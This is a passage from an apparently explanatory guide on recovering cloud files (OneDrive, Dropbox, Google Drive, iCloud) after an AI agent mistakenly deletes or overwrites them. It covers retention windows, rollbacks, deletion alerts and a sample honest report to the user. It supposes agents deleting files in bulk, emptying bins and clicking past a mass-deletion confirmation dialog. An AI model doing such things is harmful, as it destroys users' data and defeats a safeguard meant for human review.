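| Dropbox Professional, Standard, Essentials and Business | 180 days | An add-on can extend it; a data disposition policy can shorten it |
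| Dropbox Advanced, Enterprise, Education and Business Plus | 365 days | Same as the row above |

The OneDrive figures come from Microsoft's *Restore files deleted from your OneDrive*, and the iCloud figure from Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*. Dropbox updated its figures in October 2025. Google keeps files in its Trash for 30 days and then deletes them "forever".

The retention periods for personal and work OneDrive accounts are easy to confuse. In a forum answer, Kai-H told a user with a Microsoft 365 Family plan, which is a personal plan, that OneDrive's bins keep files for up to 93 days. Microsoft's own figure for personal accounts is 30 days. An agent that repeated the forum answer could give its user a deadline about two months too late.

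Work and school accounts have a second-stage bin, which receives files when someone empties the first one. The 93 days cover both stages together.

Google's additional 25 days begin when the file leaves the Trash. Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users* explains how Workspace administrators, who manage an organization's Google accounts, can restore files during that time. The files return to their old location, but the user has to share them again. Restoring a large amount of data can take several days, according to Google. For personal accounts, another version of Google's help page says owners may be able to recover files they permanently deleted within the last 25 days. They have to ask Google to recover the files, and success isn't guaranteed.

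Upgrading your plan later doesn't recover files deleted too long ago. In a reply to Alex's *Restoring deleted files*, a Dropbox moderator told a Basic user that upgrading to Professional wouldn't recover files deleted more than a month earlier.

### Who can restore a shared file

On Dropbox, any member of a shared folder can restore a file deleted from it. On OneDrive, users can restore only files that were in their own OneDrive. If an agent working for Ana deletes a file that Ben shared from his account, Ben has to restore it from his own recycle bin. Files deleted from a team's SharePoint library go to that site's recycle bin.

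On Google Drive, only the owner can restore a file from the bin, but others can copy it while it is there, according to Google. A file that seems to be missing may still exist. When someone who doesn't own a file removes it from My Drive, it disappears only for that person. When someone deletes a folder containing another person's file, Google moves the file to its owner's My Drive. The owner can find these files by searching for `is:unorganized owner:me`.

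iCloud Drive's shared folders are the riskiest. According to TidBITS, a participant can permanently delete a file from one, with a single possible way to recover it that Apple doesn't mention. The article points to a hidden `.Trash` folder inside iCloud Drive, which the Finder shows after Command-Shift-period. An answer in *iCloud Drive*, a December 2025 thread on Apple's forum, claims that only the folder's owner can restore an item that a participant has overwritten. Neither is official documentation, so after such a deletion the agent's user should ask the owner to check "Recently Deleted" immediately.

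### Overwritten files

An overwritten file isn't in any bin, because the service still has a file with that name. If an agent saves an empty spreadsheet over `budget.xlsx`, the folder has the same number of files as before, and nothing looks wrong until someone opens it. The old figures are only in the earlier versions that the service keeps in the file's version history.

Dropbox keeps previous versions for as long as it keeps deleted files. Microsoft offers earlier versions to Microsoft 365 subscribers. Google Drive keeps the last 25 days of revisions for uploaded files, so an overwritten file can become unrecoverable before a file deleted on the same day. Version history can't restore offline edits that never reached the cloud.

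Before restoring an older version, the agent should download a copy of the current one if anyone else may have edited it since the mistake. Restoring would remove their changes from the document, although the changes should still be in its history.

### Rolling back a folder or an account

If an agent has renamed, overwritten and deleted thousands of files, there are too many to repair one at a time. Some services can restore everything to an earlier point in time.

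| Service | What it rolls back | How far back | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneDrive, "Restore your OneDrive" | All changes to files and folders in the account | 30 days | Microsoft 365 subscribers |
| Dropbox Rewind | Edits, renames, additions and deletions in a folder or the account | The account's version history | Most paid plans; only administrators on team accounts, by default |
| Google Drive, "Restore file versions" | Names and contents of changed files, but not deletions | 25 days | Personal and Workspace accounts, unless an administrator turns it off |

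iCloud Drive has a "Recover All" button for deleted files, which also brings back files that the user meant to delete.

Rolling back an entire account undoes good edits as well as the deletion. Suppose an agent deletes 40 files from Ana's OneDrive on Monday and she notices on Thursday. If she rolls the account back to Monday morning, she loses three days of edits, and every file she has created since goes to the recycle bin. It is much better to restore only the 40 deleted files from the bin. Microsoft's *Restore your OneDrive* advises users to scroll to the top of the activity feed first, because selecting one activity also selects everything after it. A user who changes their mind can undo the rollback by running the restore again.

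Dropbox's Rewind can be limited to one folder, so it undoes fewer unrelated changes. Rewinding a shared folder rolls it back for every member. If somebody edits a file during the rewind, Dropbox adds a number such as "(1)" to the name of the restored version. Dropbox recommends waiting until all linked devices have synced before making further changes.

Google (2026) announced on 30 March that its tool was out of beta testing and available to both personal and Workspace accounts. The tool is meant for recovering from ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment, but it can also help after an agent has overwritten files in bulk. Google's ransomware instructions tell users to sign out of Drive for desktop first, so that damaged local files don't sync over the good versions, and to move the damaged files out of the mirrored folder before signing in again. The same precaution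 makes sense after an agent's mistake. Google Docs and Sheets don't appear in the tool, so users have to restore those from each document's history.

### When recovery fails

The retention window may have closed, or someone may have emptied the bin. An agent asked to free cloud storage could empty the bin itself, so it should always check what is in there first.

For files that had never uploaded, the remaining hope is a backup, another device, an email attachment or disk recovery software.

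A full account can also block recovery while the files are still in the bin. The anonymous user who emptied OneDrive in 2024 couldn't restore the files because they would have exceeded the account's 5 GB limit, and couldn't afford the $6 upgrade. A user in this position can restore as many files as fit, copy them to an unsynced folder, check the copies, then delete that batch from OneDrive and restore the next. Each batch takes time, so an agent should, early in the retention window, compare the account's free space with the size of the deleted files.

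### Mass-deletion alerts

Some services warn users about large deletions, but an unattended agent would miss most of these warnings.

| Alert | Trigger | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| OneDrive prompt on Windows | More than 200 files in a short time, by default | Whoever is at the screen |
| OneDrive or SharePoint email, work and school accounts | More deletions in an hour than usual; Microsoft gives no number | The OneDrive account's owner, or the person who deleted the SharePoint files |
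| Dropbox email | A large deletion, such as 32,000 files | The account holder |
| Google Drive ransomware alert | Encrypted files, not deletions | The user and administrators |

Apple's recovery guide doesn't mention an alert for iCloud Drive.

According to Microsoft's *MC888872* (2024), the OneDrive prompt appears in File Explorer, and only while OneDrive is running and not paused. Microsoft's policy documentation refers more broadly to files deleted from the local OneDrive folder, so it is unclear whether `rm` always triggers the prompt. Even if it does, an agent that deletes 150 files would stay under the threshold, and users can turn the prompt off.

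Administrators can require confirmation for every large deletion. Under that policy, OneDrive keeps the files in the cloud if nobody confirms within seven days, which suits a computer where an agent works unattended. This safeguard fails if the agent clicks "Delete all items" to clear the dialog. An agent that sees this prompt unexpectedly should leave it for the user.

An agent can use email alerts only if it has access to the mailbox, and the lack of an alert is weak evidence that no mass deletion happened. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Mass Delete Notifications for SharePoint Online and OneDrive for Business* (2018) quotes Microsoft describing its emails as "best-effort". michev.info's *OneDrive for Business "deleted a large number of files" email notification* describes the first user email its writer had received, although the writer had regularly seen the separate alerts for administrators.

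Alerts can also be false alarms. On Dropbox's forum, Pleasehelpgramma asked whether an email about more than 32,000 deleted files was a scam. The user had deleted nothing but had recently renamed and moved many files, and another forum member suggested that Dropbox had wrongly counted a renamed folder as deleted. The email also gave the last date to recover the files, which is useful when the deletion is real.

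Google's *Detect ransomware and recover files in Drive for desktop* describes a feature in certain Workspace editions that sends an alert and pauses syncing when it detects encrypted files. An ordinary `rm` shouldn't trigger it, so an agent is better off counting the files in a folder before and after its own work.

### Checking the restored files

A restored folder can look complete when some files are missing, so the agent should compare it with the record. This command lists each file's path, size and hash in OneDrive without downloading anything:

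```
rclone lsf onedrive:Projects -R --files-only --format psh --hash quickxor > after.txt
```

If the agent made the same list before it started work, comparing the two lists shows which files are missing or different. Without an earlier list, it can compare the number of files with the record, and the files' hashes with those of copies from a backup or an offline device. Otherwise, the user should open a few important documents to check them.

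The agent should also wait for the client to finish syncing, then check the folder on the computer. Restored files may return as placeholders, so the folder can take up almost no disk space even when the restore worked.

### What to tell the user

The agent should report the deletion as soon as it has stopped the damage, even if it can't fully explain what happened yet. The user needs to know what is gone, where it was deleted from, what can be recovered and until when. The agent should give an exact deadline rather than "30 days", and calculate it from the deletion date in the cloud bin, because a computer that was offline may have synced the deletion days after the command ran.

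Suppose an agent deletes a folder from Ana's personal OneDrive on 7 October 2026. It could write:

> At 10:15 today I deleted your "Projects" folder by mistake. It had 340 files (4.1 GB). OneDrive then removed 334 of them from the cloud and your office PC. Those 334 are in the recycle bin on the OneDrive website, and you can restore them until 6 November 2026. The other 6 had never uploaded, so they aren't in that bin or this laptop's. The attached list names them. It would be best not to save anything new on this laptop until we've tried to recover them. I also overwrote budget.xlsx, in a different folder, but yesterday's version is in its version history. I haven't restored anything yet. May I restore the 334 files now?

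If colleagues used the folder, the message should name them. One of them may have to restore the files, or may have a downloaded copy on a laptop that is still offline.
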